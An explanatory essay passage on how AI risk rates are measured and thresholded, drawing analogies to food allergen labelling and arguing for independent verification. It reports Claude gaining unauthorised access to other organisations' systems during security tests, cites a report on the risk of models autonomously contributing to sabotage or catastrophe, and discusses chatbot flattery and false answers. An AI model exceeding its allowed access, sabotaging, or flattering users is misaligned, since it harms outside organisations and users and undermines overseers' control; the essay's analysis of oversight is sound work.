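The rates for Mythos Preview range from less than one in 10,000 to about one in five. They measure different behaviour under different conditions, so they don't contradict each other, but a company that could choose which one to report could meet almost any threshold. Even the lowest rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the system. If an agent produces 500 responses a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean one case every 20 days.

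The choice of denominator matters just as much. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate makes Claude look about 2,500 times safer, even though the incidents are nearly the same, because it includes a great many records in which Claude had little or no opportunity to break into anything.

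#### Harms with no agreed dose

A measured rate, like the amount of peanut in a packet, is useful for a rule only when someone has decided how much is tolerable. Food regulators could decide this because allergic people have objective reactions only above a certain amount of allergen, as ASFS (2025) explains in its principles for PALs. Experts could therefore choose a point on a curve relating dose to reaction.

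Nobody has a dose-response curve for false answers, and the number of errors may be the wrong thing to plot, because some errors do far more damage than others. Flattery may be closer to an allergen, or at least to gluten, if its effects build up over many conversations. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of flattery over several weeks. A reference dose could also be set later, as happened with gluten-containing cereals, for which Codex adopted its first only in July 2026 (Celiac Disease Foundation, 2026).

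Developers describe the risk of the rarest and worst outcomes in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which the independent evaluator METR reviewed, concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two readers can agree with that phrase while one means a chance of one in 1,000 and the other one in a million, so it can't serve as a threshold.

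#### Who would set the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can choose one that its product already meets. In food, industry developed much of the method, but outside experts recommended the international doses. They published their full report in January 2023, according to Britain's Committee on Toxicity, and governments adopted the guidelines three and a half years later.

AI could have a similar division of labour. Companies would supply the data, evaluators such as METR or AISI would verify them, and a public body would decide what rate is tolerable. After the false murder tip, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic's incomplete first search supports his point, since a company can miss incidents even when it tries to count them.

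However, AI changes too quickly for a process as slow as the one used for food. The Allergen Bureau's *Codex advances Precautionary Allergen Labelling Guideline to Step 8* describes the food guidelines as "nearly two decades in the making". Peanut protein has not changed in that time, but an AI threshold based on one model's behaviour could be out of date within a year. A threshold based on harm to people would last longer, provided that evaluators could update the tests used to measure it.

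### Whether people are owed a warning anyway

One reply to the evidence on behaviour is that people have a right to know about a risk, even if few act on it. Surgeons explain the dangers of an operation even though most patients go ahead. On this view, a warning succeeds when it gives people the chance to decide, so a trial that finds no change in behaviour has measured the wrong thing.

A good argument for precautionary allergen labels is that the few people who always heed them may include those who react to the smallest amounts. It would be wrong to withhold the warning from them because other shoppers ignore it.

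The right to know is a weaker defence of the disclaimer under the chat box. A surgeon who told every patient only that "operations can go wrong" would not have properly informed them. If people are owed information, it should be information they can use, such as which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong and how often. Companies already publish some of this in help pages and safety reports, so the right to know is a reason to move it closer to the chatbot's answers.

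A weak warning can also do harm if people mistake it for protection. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels like theirs may offer "a false sense of protection". A legislator who has required a banner may consider the problem solved, and a company may spend less on fixing the fault. The FSA's rule for food avoids this by treating warning people and controlling the risk as separate duties, so a maker who must warn people still has to control the risk, including for those who will never read the label.
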